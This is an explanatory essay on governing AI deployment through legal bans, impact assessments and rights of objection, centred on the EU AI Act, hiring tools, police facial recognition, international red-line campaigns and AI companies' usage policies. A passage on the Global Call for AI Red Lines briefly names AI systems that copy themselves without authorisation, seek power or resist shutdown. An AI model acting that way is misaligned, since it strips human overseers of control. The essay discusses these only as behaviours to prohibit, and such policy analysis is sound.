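# Red lines, impact tests and rights of objection as conditions for deploying AI

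## Three ways to decide whether an AI system may be used

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare payment. Before such a system is put to use, organisations and regulators decide whether to allow it, and on what terms, in three main ways. They ban certain uses, require tests of bias and wider effects, or give the people affected a way to object to a decision and have it corrected. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, combines all three, which makes it a convenient example for comparing them.

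### The parties to the decision

For example, an employer might receive two thousand applications for forty posts and buy an AI system from a software firm to screen them. The firm is the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The applicants are affected persons, because the system helps to make a decision about them. None of them chose it, and many will never learn that it exists. The fourth party is the regulator, a public authority that supervises compliance with the rules. In the EU this is usually a national "market surveillance authority", a name that comes from product-safety law.

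The roles can overlap. Under the definitions in *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of that part of the Act, anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name is also a provider. An employer that commissions its own screening tool therefore has both sets of duties. None of the sixty-eight definitions covers the affected person, although a later article gives that person a right. This omission is roughly what one would expect of a law that borrows so much from product regulation, where the duties fall on whoever makes, sells or operates the product.

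### Bans, tests and objections

A red line rules out a use or behaviour of AI regardless of its benefits in a particular case. An employer cannot avoid a ban on emotion-reading software by showing that the software picks better sales staff, because whoever set the ban already weighed the benefits against the harms for all cases. The ban therefore applies before deployment and for as long as anyone might use the system.

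With tests, the decision waits until someone has examined the particular system. Before deployment, an organisation prepares an impact assessment, a structured record of whom the system may harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. A bias audit measures whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people, for example whether the screening tool passes over women more often than men. An impact assessment is mostly forecast, but an audit needs data, so the auditor must either run the system on past applications or wait for live ones, in which case testing continues after deployment. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compares assessments in five fields, from environmental to human rights assessment. Most took place before the project under assessment was built, though some came afterwards, to investigate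 what had gone wrong.

The rules may also require human review while the system is running. In human review, a person with the authority to change an AI recommendation examines it. A recruiter who sees only the system's top ten candidates and cannot open the other applications is not reviewing the rejections.

An objection route is a procedure by which an affected person can have a decision explained, challenged and reconsidered. The remedy is what a successful objector receives: a corrected decision, compensation, or an order to stop using the system. All of this happens after the decision, and the delay matters a good deal to a job applicant because the employer may have filled the post before anyone reconsiders the rejection.

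### How EU law treats the employer's system

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk categories, listed in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). An employer could encounter systems from all four in one round of hiring.

| Risk category | Treatment under the Act | Example from hiring |
|---|---|---|
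| Unacceptable | Prohibited | Inferring applicants' emotions from face or voice at interview |
| High | Permitted if provider and deployer meet listed conditions | Ranking or filtering CVs |
| Transparency | Permitted, with a duty to inform people | A chatbot that answers applicants' questions |
| Minimal or none | No specific requirements; voluntary codes | Software that flags discriminatory wording in a job advertisement |

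The categories apply to uses more than to products, and they can overlap. For example, emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools counts as high-risk and also carries transparency duties.

Suppose the employer's system analyses video interviews and reports that a candidate seemed anxious or enthusiastic. Article 5 of the Act forbids AI systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. Applicants are not yet in a workplace, and the ban does not mention them. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "workplace" to include candidates during selection and hiring, reasoning that the same imbalance of power exists there. This interpretation seems sound and fits the rest of the Act, which treats recruitment as part of employment. It would put the employer's software under the ban, but the guidelines are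 not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which the Commission takes to include facial expression, voice, posture and the way a person types. Software may detect that a candidate smiled but may not infer that the candidate is happy. The ban does not cover inferring emotion from the content of written text, and by that reasoning it would not cover a tool that judges the enthusiasm of a covering letter. If the tool's output fed into a candidate's score, however, the tool would be classed as high-risk.

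A high-risk use is one that can seriously affect safety or rights, so the law permits it only if listed conditions are met. Annex III of the Act lists such uses by area. Its entry on recruitment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, names systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". That wording alone covers CV ranking. The European Commission's worked examples in *Employment* add that a ranking tool stays high-risk even if recruiters can override it, so long as its scores are a primary input to their decision. Scheduling interviews, checking a professional licence against an official register and filing CVs in a searchable database fall outside the high-risk rules because they don't materially affect which candidates progress. The classification of uses between these examples is less certain. The Commission published general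 guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026, but only in draft, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

A rejected job applicant may have a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86* of the AI Act, the applicant can ask the employer, as the system's deployer, what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the employer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides such a right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this other law to be the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Although the article is in a part of the Act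 headed "Remedies", it entitles the applicant only to an explanation and does not oblige the employer to reconsider.

The ban on emotion recognition has applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules for recruitment were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties that follow. It does not name the chapter with the right to an explanation, so that right has formally applied since August 2026. It is unclear whether an applicant can already invoke it, because it applies only against users of high-risk systems and the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market before the new date unless their design later changes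 significantly. An employer that bought a CV ranker in 2026 and left its design unchanged might never come under the high-risk rules.

### Uses, capabilities and the force of a rule

The ban on reading applicants' emotions is a use ban, which forbids a purpose or practice whatever model the employer uses. The Act also bans social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them unfairly because of the score. A capability threshold is a different kind of red line, based on what a model can do, such as give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A developer can test for that before release.

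Hiring shows why the difference between a threshold and a use ban matters. A single general-purpose model, one that can do many unrelated tasks, may be able to rank CVs, guess a candidate's mood from video and draft the rejection letter. A threshold would cover the whole model or none of it. A use ban can forbid some of these tasks and permit others, but any breach happens in the employer's office, where the provider may not see it. A threshold seems better when the ability itself is dangerous, no matter who has it.

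Both ideas appear in the AI Act. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) says the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The capability test is relative, since "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. The threshold therefore rises as those models improve, and meeting it brings extra duties, not a prohibition.

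The Act's newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union left providers free to develop the underlying ability to generate images, but barred them from marketing a system that is intended for such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban is still formally on a use, but providers have to find out what their systems can do in order to comply.

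Rules also differ in who can enforce them. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, observes that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. A binding law applies to every employer in its territory, and a public authority can punish a breach. An AI company's usage policy, the contract terms that say what its models may not be used for, binds only its customers. If the policy forbade reading applicants' emotions in interviews and an employer did it anyway, the company could cut off the employer's access, but the applicants, who signed nothing, would ordinarily have no claim under the contract. A voluntary pledge is weaker still. Under the EU's AI Pact, described on the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page, companies can pledge to meet the Act's key obligations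 early. A company that breaks its pledge usually risks little beyond its reputation.

### Where the three approaches came from

Impact assessment began with the environment. The United States' National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before major projects. Governments and companies later applied the method to privacy, data protection and human rights.

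The right to object to a machine's decision developed separately, in data protection law. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, such as their performance at work. One exception allowed such decisions in connection with a contract if there were safeguards, such as letting the person give their point of view. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept a version of this right.

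Scholars brought the environmental model to algorithms at about the same time. Watkins and colleagues trace the proposals to Andrew Selbst in 2017 and to Dillon Reisman and colleagues in 2018. Canada soon required its government agencies to complete a checklist version, and in 2019 members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would have extended assessments to large companies. The EU's list of AI bans came later, with the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which included a category of "unacceptable" risk.

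### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is over who may set the limits. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), only new legislation can change the EU's list of bans. The Commission can add high-risk uses itself, through a delegated act, if they belong to one of eight listed areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already there. An AI company needs no such mandate to write a usage policy, so it can adopt limits quickly, but this also invites the complaint that nobody elected the company. Some think AI needs no new limits because legislators set the important one long ago, when they outlawed discrimination in hiring. The European Commission thinks existing legislation offers some protection, but not enough.

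People also differ on whether anyone can foresee the harm. A ban assumes that legislators can recognise a harmful practice in general, and an impact assessment assumes that an assessor can predict what one system will do in one setting. Neither assumption is reliable. The Act's original bans, which legislators settled in 2024, did not expressly cover "nudification" apps, and the EU added that ban only after such systems had come into wide use. Watkins and colleagues note that the harms of algorithmic systems tend to be scattered across many people, to change with scale and to arise when a system meets circumstances its designers never considered. They conclude that assessments will miss some harms and must be accompanied by procedures for redress. Objections do not depend on foresight, but they come only after the harm has occurred, and they work only for people who realise that something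 has gone wrong.

A rule also depends on someone being able to enforce it. The EU's first bans took effect eighteen months before the rules for enforcing them, which applied from August 2026. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, describes supervision of the bans as highly fragmented. When the forum reviewed the amended timetable in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several member states had not yet appointed authorities for certain systems. Providers and the people affected can also act, but only if they know about the misuse, as when a provider withdraws its model from a customer or an applicant complains that software analysed her face.

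## The case for banning some uses by law

The first argument for a ban is that some uses of AI wrong people even when the system works as intended. The European Commission writes in its guidelines that the practices forbidden by Article 5 of the AI Act "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and Union values". The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains two of the bans in *Prohibited practices* as protection against systems that "reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends". EU legislators reasoned similarly about predicting crime. They wrote in the Council of the European Union's text of the Act that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour", and never on behaviour that an AI system predicts merely from their personality, birthplace or level of debt. A more accurate predictor would not answer this objection, because the wrong is treating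 someone who has done nothing as a suspect.

Other supporters of bans point to harms that nobody can undo. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by campaigners on the OECD's AI policy site, concedes that fines and liability can deal with some harms, but argues that "they cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". The campaigners want developers to prove before release that a system will stay within the limits, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must show a very low probability of failure before starting it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in a statement supporting the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, warned that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". This reasoning is strongest for catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic. It is much weaker for emotion recognition in hiring, where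 an employer can reconsider an applicant, so a ban there has to rest on dignity or on distrust of whoever weighs the harms and benefits.

That distrust is easy to understand in the employer's case. The employer expects the software to save its recruiters time, while the software's errors mostly harm applicants. If the employer also decides whether the benefits justify the risks, it can reach a convenient answer without being dishonest. The European Commission guards against this when it interprets the exception for medical and safety uses of emotion recognition. It says that the necessity must be objective and that the employer's own "needs" do not count. The campaigners on the OECD's site apply the same reasoning to developers, arguing that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, "and not on the developers' ability to comply". Lobbyists can influence legislators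 too, but legislators at least weigh the benefits and risks in public.

All of this assumes that legislators can name the worst uses in advance, and their record on the AI Act is mixed. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal study, the Commission's original proposal banned manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live facial recognition by police. It left out the other four of the eight practices in the final list: emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, scraped databases of faces and the prediction of individual crimes. One of these is the practice that matters most to the employer's applicants. Legislators added all four during three years of negotiation, so it seems they can identify such practices, but slowly.

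### The eight original bans

Each ban has several conditions and applies only to a practice that meets all of them. Seven of the bans cover selling a system, putting it into service and using it. The ban on live facial recognition covers only use, so a company may still sell the equipment to a police force.

| Ban | What must be proved | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; a material distortion of behaviour, as aim or effect; significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Lawful persuasion, including ordinary advertising; lawful medical treatment |
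| Exploitation of vulnerability | Use of a weakness due to age, disability or a social or economic situation; a material distortion of behaviour, as aim or effect; significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Lawful persuasion; lawful medical treatment |
| Social scoring | Scoring of people over time by social behaviour or personal characteristics; resulting bad treatment that is in an unrelated context, unjustified or disproportionate | Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose |
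| Individual crime prediction | An assessment of someone's risk of offending, from profiling or personality traits alone | Support for a human assessment that rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime; predictions about places, companies or administrative offences |
| Scraped face databases | AI that creates or expands a facial recognition database by untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV | Searches for particular people; other data, such as voices; image collections that nobody uses to recognise people |
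| Emotion recognition | Inference of emotions from biometric data in a workplace or educational institution | Medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | Sorting of individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data sets; features that are a necessary part of another service |
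| Live facial recognition | Real-time remote identification in a publicly accessible space for law enforcement | Three listed purposes, subject to authorisation |

The bans on manipulation and exploitation depend on harm, so a chatbot that deceives its users without being likely to hurt them significantly does not breach the bans. But nobody has to prove that the company meant to cause harm, and small harms that accumulate over time can count. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of an AI-powered toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges.

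The ban on social scoring applies to private firms as well as public bodies. An employer might breach it by rejecting applicants because of a score built from their behaviour as tenants, since renting a flat has little to do with most jobs. A score based on relevant work experience would normally be a lawful evaluation for a specific purpose.

Under the ban on crime prediction, police may not use AI to pick out a likely offender based "solely" on personality traits. They may still use it to support an officer's assessment of facts already linked to a crime. The ban can also apply to private firms. The regulator's examples are firms that act for the police or have a legal duty to look for crime, such as banks checking for money laundering. It is unclear whether an employer would breach the ban by scoring job applicants on how likely they are to steal.

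The other two bans concern what companies can learn from faces and bodies. A person who posts a photograph on social media has not agreed to have it included in a facial recognition database. The European Commission also says that a company may not get round the rule by building the same database in stages, scraping one selected group after another. Under the categorisation ban, the employer could not use interview video to guess a candidate's religion from her face. The ban would not cover software that inferred her religion from a cross around her neck, because clothes and accessories are not biometric data. Discrimination law would still apply to the employer's decision.

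Only some of these bans are red lines in the strict sense. The bans on scraping faces and on biometric categorisation require no assessment of harm in the individual case. But to apply the manipulation ban, a regulator must judge whether a harm is significant, and to apply the social scoring ban, it may have to judge whether the treatment was disproportionate. These judgements are similar to those made in an impact assessment.

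### Emotion recognition at work

In the Council of the European Union's text, legislators justify banning emotion recognition in workplaces and schools by citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems. They say people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that expression varies even in the same person. They also cite the risk of discrimination, the intrusiveness of the technology and the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

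The doubts about the science cannot explain the scope of the ban. In the European Commission's examples, a call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger in its customers but not in its employees. The software is presumably as reliable for employees as for customers, but employees depend on the call centre for a living and cannot easily refuse. This imbalance of power must therefore be the main reason for the ban, so better software would weaken the case for it without removing it.

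The Commission reads the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. Medical use means therapy with certified medical devices, or help for people with particular conditions, such as autism. It does not include general stress monitoring, and an employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression among staff. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. An employer could measure the stress of someone who works with dangerous machinery, but could not then use the data to assess that person's performance. Even a permitted use must be strictly necessary, and the employer has to consider whether something less intrusive would achieve the same purpose.

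Some practices fall outside the ban. Fatigue and pain are physical states, so a system that warns a tired driver does not recognise emotions. The Commission also accepts emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, if the results do not reach the human resources department or affect the working relationship. The Act itself does not contain this exception, and a court might not accept it. But in the Commission's view, a supplier cannot avoid the ban by reporting an angry "attitude" instead of anger.

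None of this would help an employer that wants to score interviews, because an interview is not therapy and a candidate's nervousness does not usually endanger anyone's life. How regulators will treat less obvious cases is still unknown. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a year after the bans began to apply, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

### Live facial recognition by police

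The ban on "real-time remote biometric identification" is the most elaborate of the Act's eight. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. "Real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few moments. Legislators worried that the systems would make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from attending demonstrations. They also noted that errors could affect some ethnic or age groups more than others, and that police acting immediately on a match have little chance to check it.

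The Act nevertheless allows police to use it for three purposes where this is strictly necessary:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify someone suspected or convicted of an offence on a list of sixteen types, such as murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years.

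These exceptions do not themselves give the police any power. The procedure has several steps:

1. The member state passes a law permitting such use, for all three purposes or only some. Without that law, the ban has no exceptions in that country.
2. The police force assesses the effects on fundamental rights and registers the system in an EU database. In an urgent case it may register later.
3. The force sends a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority, which may approve only a necessary and proportionate use, with limits on time, place and the people sought.
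4. In an urgent case the force may begin without approval, but it must apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the force must stop at once and delete the data and results.
5. The force notifies the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use, and both report to the Commission every year.

Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. Nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because of a match. These rules do not bind Denmark and only partly bind Ireland, because the EU treaties give both countries opt-outs on policing and justice.

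The European Commission uses a city festival to illustrate the limits on live facial recognition. Police may not scan everyone at the entrances to find people with outstanding warrants. But they may look for a particular man wanted for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will be there. They may not use live recognition to find a shoplifter, because shoplifting is not on the list of offences that allow it.

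The ban does not cover a shopping centre looking for shoplifters on its own account, although the same search would be illegal if the police had asked for it. It also does not apply to recorded footage. In another of the Commission's examples, police identify the organiser of an unannounced protest by comparing CCTV recordings with photographs from social media. The Act classes this as high-risk but does not prohibit it. However, the Commission questions whether it would be strictly necessary, as data protection law for the police requires, and cites a judgment against Russia in which the European Court of Human Rights held that using facial recognition on a protester was disproportionate.

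### Military and national security uses

The Act, including its bans, does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who uses it. It therefore covers a private contractor that runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency, but not a police force that uses a former military system for ordinary law enforcement. A company that sells one system for both national security and policing must comply with the Act.

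The boundary between law enforcement and national security is hardest to draw for terrorism. Preventing an attack is one of the purposes for which police may seek authorisation, but the EU's Court of Justice also counts the prevention of terrorism as part of national security. A government could therefore try to avoid the authorisation procedure by describing an operation as national security. The Commission says that police work to protect public security counts as law enforcement and that, according to the Court, a state cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. This constrains governments, but a court could enforce the constraint only after someone outside the security services learned of the operation.

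### Proposals for international bans

The EU's bans exclude military uses, so they do not cover autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Supporters of a treaty on these weapons argue, among other things, that if no person decides to kill, it may be impossible to hold anyone to account for an unlawful death. Stanciuc (2026) took this argument as its headline, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

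On 21 November 2026, countries meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to continue talks aimed at developing rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules quickly, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Stanciuc reported that Russia had blocked formal treaty negotiations and that the 128 countries involved would keep talking until 2028.

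AFP's account of the UN talks on killer robots, carried by The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), was optimistic, while the Associated Press story on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), described the effort as stalled. The second description seems more accurate for now, since no country has accepted a new limit. The reluctant states include those that have the technology, so a treaty without them would mostly restrain countries with less to give up. Delay is also a problem, since humanitarian groups warn that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy, as *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reported.

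The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is broader and urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. By mid-2026 it had over 90 supporting organisations and more than 300 prominent signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

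The campaign offers examples of red lines without endorsing a particular list. Some are use bans: no AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons, no mass surveillance or social scoring, and no systems that pass themselves off as human. Others concern what the organisers call AI behaviours, which largely correspond to capability thresholds. These cover systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, or that nobody can shut down once meaningful human control is lost. The organisers want any treaty to have a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it.

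Limits on AI behaviour are hard to write. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* contrasts a ban on self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with a ban on "power-seeking". An AI system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task might count as seeking power, depending on the definition. The paper proposes defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. It acknowledges that developers of current language models probably could not prove compliance even with a well-defined limit, and argues that they should then change their methods. However, a government worried about falling behind its rivals might prefer to loosen the limit.

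Hostile states have reached agreements before. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments negotiated during the Cold War, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The United States and China have also agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. But software is harder to count and destroy than chemical stockpiles because anyone can copy it, and the campaign has yet to show how verification would work for a model that its developer keeps secret.

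The call's deadline for red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" is the end of 2026, which is almost certainly out of reach. The organisers' more detailed plan aims only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations by then, or an announcement of negotiations by a group of willing states. Their account of progress up to mid-2026 lists six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty, but no agreement between governments. Workshop participants repeatedly named the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. These areas are a useful starting point for a list of prohibitions, the first of the three pillars.

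### Are bans too rigid, or too full of exceptions?

Critics object that bans forbid good uses along with bad ones and cannot keep up with technology. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education is a fair example of the first problem. Some employees might welcome software that detected early signs of depression, but their employer may not provide it for that purpose, even if they consent. A supporter can reply that consent means little from someone who fears losing a job or wants to get one, and that employees can still use such software privately. This reply is persuasive for hiring but less so for a voluntary service run by an independent doctor, which legislators probably did not have in mind.

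Legislators can update the list of banned uses, as the European Parliament and Council of the European Union did in 2026 when they extended it to cover nudification apps. Removing a mistaken ban might be harder politically. Supporters accept this drawback because if officials could waive a ban for a promising product, every supplier would have a reason to ask for a waiver. They can also point out that the bans mostly apply to a specific purpose and setting, so research and other applications of the same technology remain possible.

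Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that exceptions have made the bans meaningless. They have a good case on facial recognition. A city may install cameras capable of live recognition, search the recordings afterwards and, if its country has passed the necessary law, switch on live recognition for any of sixteen types of crime. Legislators justified the exceptions by citing "a substantial public interest, the importance of which outweighs the risks". Absolute limits were meant to prevent this kind of weighing, yet a court or authority must repeat it for every request.

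Defenders of the Act reply that an exception does not leave a practice unregulated. Most systems that escape a ban count as high-risk and must meet the conditions for such systems once those rules apply. Data protection law also applies, and it has sometimes been stricter. A French court ruled against facial recognition at the entrances of two schools because badges would have been enough, and the Dutch data protection authority warned a supermarket that was using it against shoplifters. Police need a national law and outside approval to use live facial recognition, which is a serious obstacle to routine scanning of crowds. But these requirements amount to a strict licence, which will not satisfy anyone who considers the practice wrong in itself. This objection applies much less to the ban on reading applicants' emotions, because its exceptions are of almost no use to an ordinary employer.

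## The case for limits set by AI companies, and the government's objection

A legislature can take years to ban a use of AI, and the ban usually applies only within its own jurisdiction. AI companies can forbid a use of their models at any time, and their contracts also bind customers in countries that have no law on the matter.

AI companies' case rests partly on their knowledge of their models, which they have tested and have usually seen fail in ways that customers and legislators have not. In January 2026, Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War, over military use of its Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an email that the company's proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's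 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the email, which became evidence in a lawsuit. The developer's knowledge is a good argument for limits that depend on reliability, such as not letting a model choose targets, but a poor one for limits that depend on values, because a developer has no special insight into how much surveillance a free country should accept.

Companies can also act quickly. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), its rules for customers, lists fourteen revisions since February 2021. EU legislators spent three of those years negotiating the AI Act. But on the uses that matter most to job applicants, the companies seem to have followed the legislators. OpenAI's bans on inferring emotions at work and on predicting crime "solely" from personal traits closely resemble the Act's. OpenAI revised its policies to "clarify prohibitions under applicable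 laws" on 29 January 2025, days before the EU's first bans began to apply.

The companies' clearest advantage is that they control access. A regulator normally has to investigate and prove a breach before it can punish anyone, but Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company act on suspicion by warning a customer, slowing its service, or suspending or ending its access. Automatic safeguards can also block some outputs before the customer sees them.

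### Two usage policies compared

Both companies updated their policies in November 2026. Anthropic's version dates from 12 November, and OpenAI's took effect on 20 November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of general prohibitions | Weapons, disinformation, tracking people without consent, emotion recognition | Weapons, fraud, social scoring, emotion inference at work and in education |
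| High-stakes decisions | A qualified person must review the AI recommendation and be able to change it | No automation of high-stakes actions without human review |
| Telling the affected person about the AI | Required | No requirement in the policy |
| Monitoring | By a dedicated team, with real-time blocking of some outputs | Yes, "with privacy safeguards" |
| Penalties | Warning, restriction, suspension or termination | Loss of access or other penalties |
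| Appeals by customers | No procedure in the policy | Yes |
| Government customers | Tailored contracts, if Anthropic considers the safeguards adequate | National security and law enforcement uses only after OpenAI's review and approval |

The prohibitions overlap a good deal, but they differ on policing and emotion recognition. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, from opening an investigation to granting parole, while OpenAI allows law enforcement uses that it has approved. Anthropic bans emotion recognition everywhere, and OpenAI bans it only in workplaces and education. Both allow it for medical and safety reasons, as the AI Act does.

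Neither set of prohibitions is absolute. Anthropic calls its list "universal", but it may agree to different restrictions with a government customer if it judges them adequate. OpenAI may grant exceptions to chosen partners case by case, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that express permissions in existing agreements continue. Most of these prohibitions are therefore better described as defaults than as red lines, and each company decides privately when to waive them.

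OpenAI attaches some conditions to every national security use. Customers must preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and comply with the company's prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance. These conditions concern nearly the same two subjects as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### What the policies mean for job applicants

Suppose the employer's screening tool runs on one of these companies' models. Anthropic names "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" as a high-risk use. Before the employer acts on a recommendation, someone with relevant training or experience must "meaningfully review" it, and the employer must clearly tell the applicant that AI produced it, though not which model. Anthropic waives the review for a few decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but hiring is not among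 them. A recruiter therefore has to review the recommended candidates as well as the rejected ones. At three minutes each, reviewing two thousand applications would take a hundred hours, much of the time the employer hoped to save.

The employer's duties under OpenAI's policy are lighter and vaguer. A human must review high-stakes decisions about employment, but the policy does not specify the reviewer's qualifications or how thorough the review must be. It also does not require the employer to tell applicants about the AI, so they might never find out in countries where the law does not require disclosure. OpenAI also forbids evaluating people on their "personal traits". Read literally, that would rule out a tool that scores candidates for conscientiousness. OpenAI probably means something closer to social scoring, since that is one of its examples, but an employer cannot be sure.

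Anthropic's conditions do not cover internal summaries and analysis that stop short of the final recommendation. An employer could have Claude summarise each CV and leave the ranking to a recruiter, who might have time to read only the summaries. Claude would then strongly influence who gets an interview without making a recommendation that the policy counts as high-risk.

If the employer wanted to read emotions from video interviews, Anthropic's ban would clearly apply, even in a country with no law against it. Unlike the EU's ban, it is not limited to biometric data, so it might also cover a tool that judges the enthusiasm of a covering letter. OpenAI's ban, like the AI Act, raises the question of whether a job interview takes place in "the workplace".

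Neither policy requires the employer to measure whether its tool rejects women more often than men, although Anthropic does prohibit discrimination. Both companies would also find it hard to enforce the duty of human review. Through monitoring, they may see that a customer is submitting CVs and asking for scores, but they cannot see whether a recruiter opened the applications before sending the rejections. OpenAI offers appeals to customers who think it has enforced its policy wrongly, but neither policy gives rejected applicants a way to appeal.

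### From capability thresholds to release decisions

Usage policies apply to customers, but the large developers also have safety frameworks that apply to their own conduct. Under these frameworks, a company sets capability thresholds and tests each new model against them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards before releasing it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI may deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to such harm, and it needs safeguards even during development. Similarly, under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company reviews the case for its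 safety before an external launch.

Reaching a threshold therefore tends to change the terms of a release rather than prevent it. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with stricter security and filters. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. These thresholds don't protect the job applicants, because a model can reject them unfairly without having a dangerous capability.

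### Pledges that companies later dropped

A company can drop its own limits as quickly as it adopts them. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025 and promised instead to use human oversight and to respect widely accepted principles of international law. Two of its senior executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help to support national security. Their argument is serious, but the change replaced a pledge that outsiders could check with one that depends on Google's judgement.

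On 10 January 2024, OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare" from the uses its policy prohibited, but kept a ban on developing weapons. Its changelog describes that day's revision only as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service. Earlier, in October 2022, OpenAI had stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register. It has since restored prior approval for some customers, such as national security users and services that resell access to its models.

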